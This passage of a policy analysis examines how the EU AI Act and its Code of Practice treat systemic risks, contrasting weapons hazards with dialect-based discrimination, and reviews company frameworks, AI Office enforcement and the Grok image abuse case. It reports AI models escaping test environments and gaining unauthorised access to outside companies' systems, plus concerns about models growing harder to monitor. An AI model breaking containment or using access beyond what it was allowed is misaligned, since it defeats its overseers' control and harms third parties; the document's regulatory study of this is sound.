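The drafters decided that CBRN risk is systemic, so providers don't have to establish this for each model. For discrimination, the provider must check whether the risk has three "essential characteristics", which repeat the conditions in Article 3(65) on high-impact capabilities, impact on the Union market and spread across the value chain.

The dialect fault easily meets the last condition. Hacker and colleagues think large-scale discrimination meets the market condition too, because biased hiring tools stop employers from finding the most suitable workers and biased credit scoring restricts people's access to loans.

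A provider is most likely to exclude discrimination under the condition about capabilities. Hacker and colleagues think this condition can be read in three ways. If it refers to broad categories of risk, such as cyberattacks or discrimination, hardly anything qualifies, because older models pose risks in the same categories. If it covers any capability that advanced models have, including those shared with weaker models, such as writing text, many more kinds of harm qualify. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open rule, but they conclude that the law supports a reading between these two, under which a risk counts if its probability and severity, taken together, are significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others.

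This is much the same as asking whether a risk grows substantially with capability, so the answer depends on evidence about each harm. For bias, Hacker and colleagues find the evidence mixed. Larger models trained on human or AI feedback can show less of some explicit biases, but implicit bias seems to increase with size in Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT models. They still conclude that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk, partly because people use the most advanced models for more purposes and trust them more.

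A provider could object that this argument depends on how many people use a model, and that a cheap, mediocre model may have more users than the best one. The argument is stronger where people use a model because it is more capable. An employer will let a model rank job applicants only if it does the job reasonably well, so the damage from the dialect fault may grow as the model improves, even if the bias stays the same.

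For other societal harms, the test's results have little to do with how much each harm matters. Hacker and colleagues note that larger and newer models tend to make fewer factual errors, so they see at best a "narrow road" to treating false information as a systemic risk. They think environmental damage qualifies, because the most advanced models use disproportionately more energy.

The chairs and vice-chairs preferred a narrow reading. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they urged the Commission to state that the obligations apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". They were mainly worried about how many companies the duty would cover. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, and they expected the compute threshold to capture far more than the most advanced models within a few years.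 But that wording would also limit which risks each provider has to assess, and discrimination would be among the easiest to exclude.

A provider that excludes it takes some legal risk, because the Code cannot override the Act. If a court read Article 3(65) more broadly than the provider did, the provider could be in breach of Article 55 even though it had followed the Code's procedure.

### Characteristics that favour one kind of harm

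Appendix 1.2 also lists six "contributing characteristics" for the provider to consider. Help with a pathogen and the dialect fault compare as follows.

| Contributing characteristic | Help with a pathogen | Dialect fault |
|---|---|---|
| Increases with the model's capabilities | Yes | Mixed evidence |
| Increases with the model's reach | Somewhat, though one attacker is enough | Yes |
| Can happen faster than people can respond | Yes | Rarely, because the harm builds up slowly |
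| Can set off other harms | Yes | Sometimes, as when a lost job leads to debt |
| Is hard to reverse | Yes | Partly, because retraining does not undo past decisions |
| Needs only a few people or events to cause great damage | Yes | Arguably, because one company trains the model |

The pathogen clearly has five of the six characteristics, while the dialect fault clearly has one. A provider that counted them would usually rank catastrophic hazards above societal harms. But the Code contains no instruction to count them, no minimum number and no weights, so a provider could reasonably find that reach outweighs the other characteristics.

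Two of the Code's recitals strengthen the case for treating the dialect fault as a systemic risk. Where the appendix is unclear, signatories should interpret it in light of both the probability and the severity of harm, and harm from a fault that affects users every day is highly probable. Signatories also accept a precautionary principle, which means they should extrapolate from current adoption rates when they identify risks. If recruiters were quickly adopting a model, its provider would have a reason to consider discrimination before anyone had measured the damage.

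The Code also lists discriminatory bias among the model tendencies that can be sources of systemic risk. Suppose a model's safety filter handles a dialect poorly and lets through a question about pathogens that it would have blocked in the standard language. The bias would then contribute to a CBRN risk, so the provider would have to address it even if it had dismissed discrimination as a risk in its own right.

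When a provider looks for systemic risks, it must consider the capabilities and tendencies listed in the Code as possible sources, but it must run the full tests only for the risks it then identifies. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), a study of whether benchmarks can show compliance with the Act, slightly overstates this requirement by describing those capabilities and tendencies as things that providers must evaluate.

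### Two risks through the full assessment

If the provider does identify large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, most of the rules for CBRN risks then apply to it as well.

| Step | CBRN | Large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Automatic | Only if the provider finds it systemic |
| Scenarios, tests and estimates | Required | Required once identified |
| Deciding what is acceptable | Measurable risk tiers | Risk tiers, or other criteria if tiers do not suit |
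| Outside evaluation | Required, with two exceptions | Required once identified, with the same exceptions |
| Model Report | Results and reasons for release | The same if identified; otherwise a description of the selection process |

The provider begins with scenarios. For CBRN, it might describe a trained biologist who uses the model to get past a difficult step in making a weapon. For discrimination, it might describe employers whose different hiring tools are all built on the same model, so that an applicant is marked down for their dialect at every company.

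The provider then gathers information that does not depend on its own model. For weapons, it might review the scientific literature or interview experts. For discrimination, the Code suggests surveys, community consultations and other research into how models affect people, including vulnerable groups.

The tests that follow must match both the skills of likely attackers and how the provider expects people to use the model. Testers checking whether the model would help someone with a pathogen may therefore need a version without its usual safeguards. To check for the dialect fault, testers would put the model into something like a hiring tool and compare its ratings of the same application in two dialects. Providers had argued in the drafting dispute that discrimination depends too heavily on deployment to measure in a model alone. Realistic testing partly answers that objection, although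 nobody can anticipate every product.

Under the Code, each test team should have adequate time, staff and computing power, and 20 business days counts as enough time for most risks and methods. This modestly addresses the concern that work on one harm will take time from work on another.

Next, the provider estimates the probability and severity of harm, in numbers or in words. It might rate help with a pathogen as unlikely but extremely severe, and the dialect fault as almost certain but moderate in each case. The provider must also judge whether the model's overall systemic risk is acceptable, but the Code does not explain how to compare the two harms. If the provider has left out discrimination, this judgement will omit it too.

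#### Deciding what is acceptable

The main formal difference is in Measure 4.1, which requires the provider to define measurable tiers for CBRN based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached. One tier might be the ability to explain published biology, and a higher one might be the ability to guide a novice through the hard steps towards a weapon.

Discrimination fits this scheme badly because bias is a tendency rather than a capability. The provider may therefore use other criteria, such as a maximum gap between groups in the quality of answers. It must explain these criteria in its safety framework and finalise that framework at least two weeks before release. CSET considers it critical that providers set acceptance thresholds in advance, so that they cannot adjust their tolerance when they want to release a model. Setting a limit on bias in advance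 has the same benefit.

If the model exceeds the limit, the provider may not release it until it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Under this rule, discrimination can stop a release just as a weapons risk can, but whether it does depends largely on the limit, which the provider chooses.

ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice*, an assessment by a Dutch organisation that took part in the drafting, objects to this for both kinds of harm. ALLAI considers every systemic risk unacceptable and thinks companies should not decide how much risk the public must bear. Taken literally, the first point would probably rule out any capable model, since no provider can reduce these risks to zero. ALLAI more practically proposes that providers should have to show what public benefit justifies releasing a model despite the risk.

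#### Outside evaluators

The provider must also have independent evaluators test the model for each identified risk, unless the provider looks for qualified evaluators but fails to appoint any, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model can be one that was already on the market when the Code was published.

This exception is likely to help providers more with discrimination than with CBRN. A new flagship model will usually score higher on tests of biology knowledge than its predecessor and so fail the comparison, but it may well do no worse on bias tests. However, a provider that has identified discrimination as a risk specific to the most advanced models cannot easily justify skipping the outside evaluation by comparing its model with a much weaker one.

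ALLAI objects that similar models can pose different risks depending on who uses them, how and where. This matters particularly for the dialect fault, because its effects depend heavily on the product. The Code partly accounts for this objection, since a provider cannot use the exception if it foresees a materially different scenario for the new model.

### What the provider must explain

If a provider does not select discrimination as a systemic risk, Measure 7.3 still requires it to describe in its Model Report to the AI Office how it looked for systemic risks among the five types, including risks to fundamental rights. The provider must also explain its assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into products. The AI Office normally receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, and it can ask for records of the provider's key decisions.

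The Code requires the provider to describe the process, but does not explicitly require a separate reason for each risk the provider rejected. The provider might meet this requirement by briefly stating that it considered discrimination and found it no worse than in less advanced models.

The Code requires rigorous tests only after the provider has decided that a risk is systemic, but for discrimination that decision depends partly on how biased the model is compared with weaker ones. The provider must use relevant information it already has, which may include its own bias tests, but nothing clearly obliges it to run new tests before deciding. The Code avoids this problem for CBRN risks by making the assessment automatic.

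Evidence from actual use may lead a provider to reconsider a risk it had rejected. Providers must monitor their models after release, for example by collecting user feedback or talking to affected groups, and take the findings into account when they next look for systemic risks. Such monitoring should work well for the dialect fault. In July 2026, the AI Office discussed with signatories how such data could complement tests before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

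Incident reporting applies whether or not the provider identified the risk. If its model leads to an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, the provider must report this within 15 days of learning of the model's involvement. The limit is 10 days for a death, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The second draft's narrower focus had left out fundamental rights. But when a breach consists of many individually minor decisions, somebody has to notice the pattern and recognise it as a breach before the provider can report it.

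The public may see very little of this. Providers have to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive material. MLex's *Civil society, academics ask to enhance transparency in EU code* (2025) reports that a group of civil society organisations and academics asked for more openness three days before the Code was published. Their case is stronger for discrimination than for CBRN, because detailed CBRN results could help an attacker.

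### How lawmakers and scholars judged the compromise

Some members of the European Parliament criticised the text and then endorsed it within about a week. *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that a cross-party group protested to the Commission on 9 July 2025, the day before publication, about the late removal of public transparency measures and the weakening of risk assessment. The group included Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, who chaired Parliament's working group on the Act. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the members also complained that the Commission had not consulted Parliament on the changes, although most providers had reportedly received the full text.

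By 16 July, Benifei and McNamara were calling the Code a "compromise that retains core protections", according to MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act's code of practice* (2025). According to the summary of their statement in CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* (2025), they thought the Code balanced the concerns of industry and civil society, including on fundamental rights, but that its effect would depend on the AI Office. Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reports that they welcomed a first level of protection but worried about its implementation.

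These positions are compatible. The rules would apply from 2 August, companies were about to decide whether to sign the Code, and a public rejection by Parliament's leading members would have given them a reason to refuse. Benifei told IAPP that providers had won important concessions and so had no excuse for not upholding the Code. But his approval does not mean the text fully met the negotiators' objection in March that assessing rights risks would be voluntary. The final Code requires providers to consider those risks but largely lets them decide whether to assess them fully.

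Rights organisations disagreed about how much had changed. ALLAI welcomed the removal of the separate list and thought the Code no longer treated risks to fundamental rights as secondary. WITNESS wrote in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that the result was more balanced than earlier drafts, but that the drafters had still put companies' interests ahead of stronger rights protections. According to IAPP, the Computer & Communications Industry Association Europe complained in a press release that the Code remained too prescriptive and went beyond the Act.

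Hacker and colleagues are less satisfied than ALLAI. They describe a "fundamental rights gap" and doubt that providers and the AI Office will give much attention to risks beyond the four specified. ALLAI is right that providers must now include fundamental rights in their search for risks, but Hacker and colleagues better describe the likely effect, because providers can drop discrimination after that search but not CBRN risks.

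They trace much of the problem to the Act itself. They would remove its link to the most advanced models. They would also delete its condition about the Union market, since harm to rights or democracy may not show up in a market. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) similarly argues that the Act makes systemic risk a flexible but uncertain legal category. If so, revising the Code to add discrimination to the specified risks would not settle the disagreement about what the law requires.

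Until the law changes, the AI Office has to judge whether a provider's reasons for leaving out a risk are good enough. The chairs and vice-chairs recommended expanding its safety unit to 100 people and recruiting technical experts like those who had joined Britain's AI Security Institute from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Such experts could examine a provider's CBRN tests closely. Unless the office also hires people who study discrimination, it will find it harder to challenge a provider that dismisses the dialect fault in a single paragraph.

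## What providers assessed and the AI Office enforced, 2025 to 2026

The systemic-risk duty took effect in August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce it for the first year. Most of the public evidence about that year consists of documents that companies chose to publish. The Commission gained this power on 2 August 2026, a few weeks after AI models at OpenAI broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems.

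### Who signed the Safety and Security chapter

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 21 companies have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, which develops the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) had reported it would. That chapter requires providers to consider sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults when they list possible risks, which later became awkward for xAI because of its image generator.

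Meta refused to sign any part of the Code of Practice. Euronews (2025) quoted Meta's complaint that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". TechInformed found no Chinese company among the first signatories, and DeepSeek is not on the Commission's list either.

The number of signatures is a poor measure of how much testing takes place. The chapter matters only to the few providers whose models come under the duty, and many of the 21 signatories are small companies that may never train such a model. Meta has not signed but must still comply with Article 55. Its assessment could be broader than a signatory's, because Meta must apply the Act's definition directly rather than rely on the Code's list of four risks, or narrower, because Meta has not promised to follow the Code's procedure for finding other risks.

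### What the published frameworks cover

Signatories send their safety frameworks and Model Reports to the AI Office but do not always have to publish even a summary. If a public document does not mention discrimination, the company may never have considered it, may have considered and rejected it, or may have assessed it in a report that only the AI Office has seen.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published safety policies. Seven of them have signed the chapter: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Meta, also on the list, has not signed. Mistral AI has signed and may still have given the AI Office a framework, although it is not on the list.

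OpenAI has published a Frontier Governance Framework for the Code and California's frontier AI law. It covers all four specified risks and, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, has capability tiers for each. The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has capability levels for CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation, and covers AI research and misalignment together in a separate section. The table compares these two documents with frameworks that three other signatories published shortly before the Code was finalized.

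| Company and document | CBRN and cyber offence | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation | Discrimination or privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Tiers for both | Tiers | Tiers | Not among its four areas |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Levels for both | Levels for automated AI research, and for stealth and situational awareness | A capability level | No level |
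| Microsoft, February 2025 | Levels for both | Levels for advanced autonomy | No level | No level |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Thresholds for both | Threshold for automated AI research | No threshold | No threshold |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Thresholds for CBRN, with cyber under study | Thresholds for automated AI research | No threshold | No threshold |

The last three rows show what companies covered when they could choose. These rows are a baseline, and later versions may differ. None of the five documents lists any societal harm except manipulation as a risk that needs its own tier.

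#### Manipulation returns to the frameworks

The clearest change between the early and later documents is in how they treat harmful manipulation. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories tracked in its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, and said it would handle the problem through usage rules and other means. Three months later the final Code made harmful manipulation a compulsory risk category, and OpenAI's framework for the Code now covers it. This is fairly good evidence that a required list can return a harm to a company's formal framework after the company had decided to handle it less formally.

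Google's case is similar but less clear. In September 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical capability level for manipulation, the level of ability at which it expects severe harm without added safeguards. It attributed the change to lessons from earlier versions and work with outside experts, so the Code may have been only one of several reasons.

*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (Axios, 2025) quotes Google's definition of manipulation risk, which covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts. A company representative told Axios that Google had developed new tests, some with human participants. Because the framework lists manipulation under misuse, it fits a campaign that uses the model to mislead voters, but it fits less well when a model gradually misleads its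 own users without anyone intending it.

According to Blockport, OpenAI defines systemic risk as a foreseeable chance that a model causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. This threshold would be much harder to apply to societal harms. The dialect fault could never meet it, however many people it affected, because its harm comes from millions of separate conversations. Most manipulation would not meet it either, so it is odd that OpenAI's framework covers manipulation.

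One explanation is that the definition was written for California's law, since the same document serves both that law and the Code. If OpenAI also used that definition to decide which further risks to assess under the Code, it would have excluded nearly all societal harms before looking at any evidence. That would be hard to reconcile with the Code, under which providers start with five types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights.

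#### Bias tests outside the framework

Companies do test their models for bias. The 2025 system cards for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 include results on BBQ, a set of questions designed to test whether a model falls back on stereotypes about social groups. A system card is a report that a company publishes with a model, and it can overlap with the Model Report that the company sends to the AI Office.

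These tests affect the companies' decisions less than the tests for specified risks do. A high score on a biology test can move a model into a tier that requires stronger safeguards, but neither company's framework sets a level of bias that would delay a release. BBQ's questions are also in standard English, so a model could score very well and still give dialect speakers worse advice.

Companies could explain their choices more fully without revealing dangerous information. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the Code. In the August 2025 version, the developer considers risks such as the concentration of power and threats to free expression and economic security, and promises to publish its reasons for including or excluding each one. METR does not present the template as ideal, but even a short published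 reason would let outsiders tell whether a company had rejected a risk or overlooked it.

A tier can also be precise. The template's example for cyber offence is a model that can succeed half the time at hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. A company could set an equally precise limit on dialect bias.

Even for catastrophic hazards, the frameworks leave much to the companies' discretion. The outside analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the April 2026 update's new capability levels and stricter security standard, but finds the governance section thin and the framework still dependent on internal judgement. A company can therefore have a tier for a risk without anyone outside the company having checked how it applies the tier.

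### The first requests for information

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the four main powers the Commission gained in August 2026. It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model and require access to it, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises the procedural rules, in force since 10 August, on how providers must give access to a model and on proceedings that may end in a fine.

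The Commission used the mildest of these powers first. On 24 August, the AI Office sent model providers their first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the office's approach up to then as very cooperative.

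Henna Virkkunen described the Commission's questions to AI developers in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how companies prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. It sent the questions only to some developers of the most advanced models because it was already in close contact with others.

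Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Virkkunen said it had contacted companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions about copyright. Those duties come from Article 53, not from the systemic-risk duty, and they are easier to check. An official can see within minutes whether a company has published the summary, but has to understand the model and how people use it to judge whether the company was right to leave discrimination out of its Model Report. The Commission sent more requests about copyright, as the multitask model would predict.

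None of the subjects Virkkunen named was a societal harm. Monitoring use after release could reveal one, since a company might notice the dialect fault by comparing complaints from different groups of users. But a company could also answer a question about monitoring by describing how it catches hackers, and nothing in Virkkunen's account would lead it to mention discrimination.

### Hugging Face and the later requests

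In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a restricted test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. These incidents combined two of the specified risks, cyber offence and loss of control.

The incident has some bearing on the earlier dispute over the Code because the victim, Hugging Face, had taken part in it. In March 2025, the company asked the drafters to move loss of control to the optional list, partly because it thought the evidence was too weak. The break-in makes it much harder to argue that companies lack a factual basis for assessing the risk, although it was not a catastrophe and does not show how likely one is.

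According to 高, Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, and he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI notified the EU after the post was published.

On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not publicly discussed a recall in connection with particular incidents before.

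By early October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the attacks, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel that the Commission's questions included whether companies run models in environments the models cannot escape.

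By late November, the Commission had asked both companies for more detailed information, according to a news report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This question goes beyond the incidents, because a company that cannot follow what its model is doing would find any kind of harm harder to detect.

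The Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. By early December it had not announced a fine or an order to change or withdraw a model.

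### Whether the duty applies inside the laboratory

Any formal case would have to deal with the Act's exemption for research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, since both incidents happened during tests. The lawyers cited by The Next Web think this exemption puts the incidents outside the Act. Stanciuc cites people familiar with the matter who take the opposing view that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

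Under the Commission's guidelines, which METR quotes in its template, a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run, and providers must assess systemic risk continuously from then on. Later versions built from the same training run count as the same model. If a model that escaped shared its training run with a version already on sale in the EU, the Commission could therefore argue that the escaped model was on the market and the exemption did not apply. A court could reject this argument, because guidelines cannot override the Act.

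The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that exclusion probably does not help the Commission. The Act uses the phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so it would be hard to apply to a model that got out by accident.

This difficulty hardly arises for societal harms. The dialect fault does no damage until people use the model, usually after the company has placed it on the market, whereas loss of control can do damage during testing. The Act's basic trigger comes from product law and suits harm to customers better than harm from an unfinished product. A separate law on catastrophic hazards could set an earlier trigger, such as the start of training, but legislators could also amend the single duty to do the same. The problem is therefore a stronger reason to change the trigger than to create a second regime.

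### Societal harms and the other EU rules

Public reports up to early December 2026 describe no enforcement step under Article 55 on discrimination, privacy or harm to democratic debate. Officials and companies may not have disclosed every step, however. The AI Office has not published its full questions, and it could have used the additional ones on Article 55 to ask companies how they select their risks.

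CBRN and harmful manipulation are also absent from the reported questions. The AI Office seems to have concentrated on the two specified risks that had just materialised, and on general safeguards such as security and outside evaluation. This counts somewhat against the idea that it favoured catastrophic hazards as a category, because a chemical or biological attack, which had not occurred, would be at least as catastrophic as a break-in at a software company.

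Some societal harms from ChatGPT now fall under the Digital Services Act, because the Commission has designated it as a very large online search engine. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* summarises an analysis by Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, who regards the Digital Services Act as the main framework for risks from ChatGPT's design and use, including risks to fundamental rights, elections and minors. OpenAI would therefore have to consider some harms that it can leave out under the AI Act.

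For the dialect fault, the designation helps people who use ChatGPT itself to write a job application, but not applicants whom an employer screens with a different product built on the same model. Böswald points out that the Digital Services Act does not regulate how companies build or train models, so neither law can replace the other. She recommends that the Commission's two enforcement teams connect their assessments through a shared risk matrix. The EU would then have separate regimes with roughly the kind of link that advocates of a single duty fear will not form without such a duty.

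The Commission is also working on rights through the rules for high-risk systems. In November 2026 it asked for comments on a template for the Act's fundamental rights impact assessments, according to Uuk. The AI Office developed the template with help from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. But the Omnibus delayed these assessments, so for now they do not protect speakers of the dialect.

The bodies that advise the AI Office have broader expertise than its early questions suggest. The 60 experts on its scientific panel have experience in fields including frontier AI, auditing and societal impact, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). In November a second body, the Advisory Forum, elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe as one of its two co-chairs. She had co-written one of the main criticisms of the Code's third draft. At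 the same meeting the AI Office presented recent developments in capabilities, incidents and automated AI research, and forum members discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for their own work. Advisers can raise neglected harms this way, but they cannot send requests to companies.

### Who asked for stronger enforcement

In November 2026, three AI safety organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to the European Council, which brings together the leaders of the member states. Members of the European Parliament Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper joined them, as did researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, the signatories argued that systemic risk had changed drastically in 2026 because the newest models had acquired dangerous cyberattack capabilities and AI systems had attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control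 incidents.

They asked the EU to enforce the Act and the Code fully, using every step from model evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted it to support Canada's proposed international Technology Stability Board for AI. Most usefully for this question, they asked the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies declare, for example about computing power and test results.

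Verification would matter at least as much for societal harms. When a provider decides that discrimination is not specific to advanced capabilities, the AI Office relies almost entirely on the provider's own account. If the office could run its own tests, it could check for the dialect fault directly.

All the letter's examples, in Uuk's summary, are catastrophic hazards. The Future Society and Pour Demain had also signed the joint letter of March 2025, which objected to optional treatment of fundamental rights. They could easily support both letters, because fully enforcing the Code includes enforcing its procedure for finding other risks. Their emphasis probably changed more because of the summer's events than because they had changed their minds about rights.

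In April 2026 a group of rights organisations wrote to the negotiators of the Omnibus to defend other parts of the Act. They called the procedure deeply flawed and said the proposal went far beyond the technical changes the Commission had promised (Amnesty International, *Open Letter*). In the same letter, they welcomed the decision of Parliament and Council to keep registration of high-risk systems in an EU database, including systems whose providers had assessed them as not high-risk, but objected that the public would not see a provider's reason for exempting itself (EDRi, *Open Letter*, 2026).

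That objection also applies to the Code, under which a provider can leave discrimination out of its risk assessment without publishing its reasons. However, the letter is about AI systems, not how the AI Office supervised models. The rules for high-risk systems contain most of the Act's detailed protection against discrimination, so it made sense for organisations with few staff to defend those first. If safety organisations press for enforcement of the model duty while rights organisations are busy elsewhere, the AI Office will hear more about catastrophic hazards, even if nobody objects to work on societal harms.

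### How much the incidents explain

The AI Office's choice of subjects fits the crowding-out argument. With limited staff, it looked at harms that it could easily observe, such as a break-in at a named company. Its safety unit had only about 40 people, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in the Future of Life Institute's newsletter, compared with the 100 that the Code's chairs had recommended. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, even for the risks on which the office was concentrating.

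But almost any competent regulator would have asked about these incidents first, including one that cared equally about both kinds of harm. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the duty crowds out work on societal harms, and that a regulator would focus on the incidents with a probability of 95% if it does and 85% if it does not. Seeing that focus should raise their estimate only to about 53%. Stronger evidence is hard to get because the incidents became public before the Commission sent its first formal request.

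The companies' frameworks are better evidence, since some are older than the incidents. Google's April 2026 version had levels for the four specified risks but none for discrimination. However, the large developers' frameworks had mostly left discrimination out before the Code existed, and some of the same companies published bias results elsewhere. Strictly, crowding out would mean that effort on societal harms had fallen. The documents instead show that the Code's second route did not visibly add discrimination to the frameworks, which is a weaker complaint but still a serious one for a duty that is supposed to cover discrimination.

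If covering societal harms diluted work on catastrophic hazards, companies that added manipulation to their frameworks should have done less about weapons and cyberattacks. Google added manipulation in September 2025, then introduced new capability levels and a stricter security standard in April 2026. This is some evidence against dilution, although frameworks show what companies promise, not how many people work on it. Containment failed at two companies while the duty was in force, but no public account attributes the incidents to time spent on manipulation or any other societal harm. Companies that never identified discrimination as a systemic risk did not have to give it the full assessment, so whether a much broader list would cause dilution remains untested.

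The Code gives the AI Office a way to get better evidence, because signatories must give the people responsible for systemic risks appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis, covers this requirement and the four kinds of responsibility that companies must assign. The AI Office could ask each company how many evaluator-days it spent on each risk, including risks it considered and rejected, for models released before and after July 2026. A fall in bias testing as cyber work grew would support the crowding-out argument, and fewer days spent on CBRN at companies with broader lists would support the dilution argument.

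## Sexual images made with Grok, and the laws that were used

In the summer of 2026, the AI Office concentrated on AI models that had broken into other companies' systems. Half a year earlier, a societal harm drew just as much attention, when users of the social network X got xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. xAI had signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which lists child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) as examples of possible systemic risks. But the Commission opened its case under the Digital Services Act (DSA), and legislators then added a new ban to the AI Act.

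### What Grok produced

Grok has its own account on X, which users can tag in a post to ask for an answer or an image. In August 2025 xAI added a "Spicy Mode" for adult content to Grok's separate website. Over the following months, X users increasingly tagged Grok under other people's photographs and asked it to edit them, for example to put a woman in a bikini, and Grok posted the edited pictures publicly.

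The most detailed measurements are in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics. Its researchers collected 50,000 posts asking Grok for images and 20,000 images that Grok posted between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, without filtering by content. In 53% of the images, people wore very little, and 81% of those people were women. About 2% of the images showed somebody who appeared to be under 18, including children under five, and 6% showed public figures.

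These percentages describe clothing and apparent age, not whether an image was illegal. The apparent minors were not always in minimal clothing. Some people may have asked for pictures of themselves, but such requests probably explain few of the images, because 95% of the posts that tagged Grok were replies to somebody else's post.

*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a Center for Countering Digital Hate figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse across the platform. This does not contradict the much smaller AI Forensics figure of about 400 images, or 2% of its sample, because AI Forensics counted images by apparent age and sampled only one week.

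Plain requests were enough to get Grok to make these images. On 9 January, X limited image generation to paying subscribers, which changed who could make the images more than what Grok would make. Verified users made 22% of images before the change and nearly all of them afterwards. On 13 and 14 January, less than 10% of images showed people in minimal clothing, down from about half. On 15 January, X announced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. AI Forensics reported that Grok could still produce sexualised images on 20 January.

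Such a large fall within two weeks suggests that xAI could have introduced effective safeguards earlier, although paying subscribers may simply have asked for different pictures. The EU was not solely responsible for the change, since by mid-January authorities in France, Britain and California were investigating, and Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok.

### The duty on large platforms

Article 34 of the DSA requires very large platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks from the design, functioning or use of their services. Yaşar (2026), in *Digital Services Act as AI governance*, lists four groups of risks: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic discourse, elections and public security; and gender-based violence and harm to public health, minors and well-being.

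Article 35 requires the company to reduce these risks, for example by testing and changing its algorithms. It reports once a year and must also separately assess its risks before it introduces a feature that could seriously change them.

The European Commission opened its case on 26 January 2026. It is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions, including illegal content and gender-based violence, and whether X sent the Commission the required assessment before introducing those functions (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

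The DSA suited this harm better than Article 55 of the AI Act in one respect. Sexual images of children are illegal throughout the EU, and the DSA names gender-based violence as a risk in its own right. The Commission therefore did not have to show that the harm was specific to the most advanced models, as it might have had to under the AI Act.

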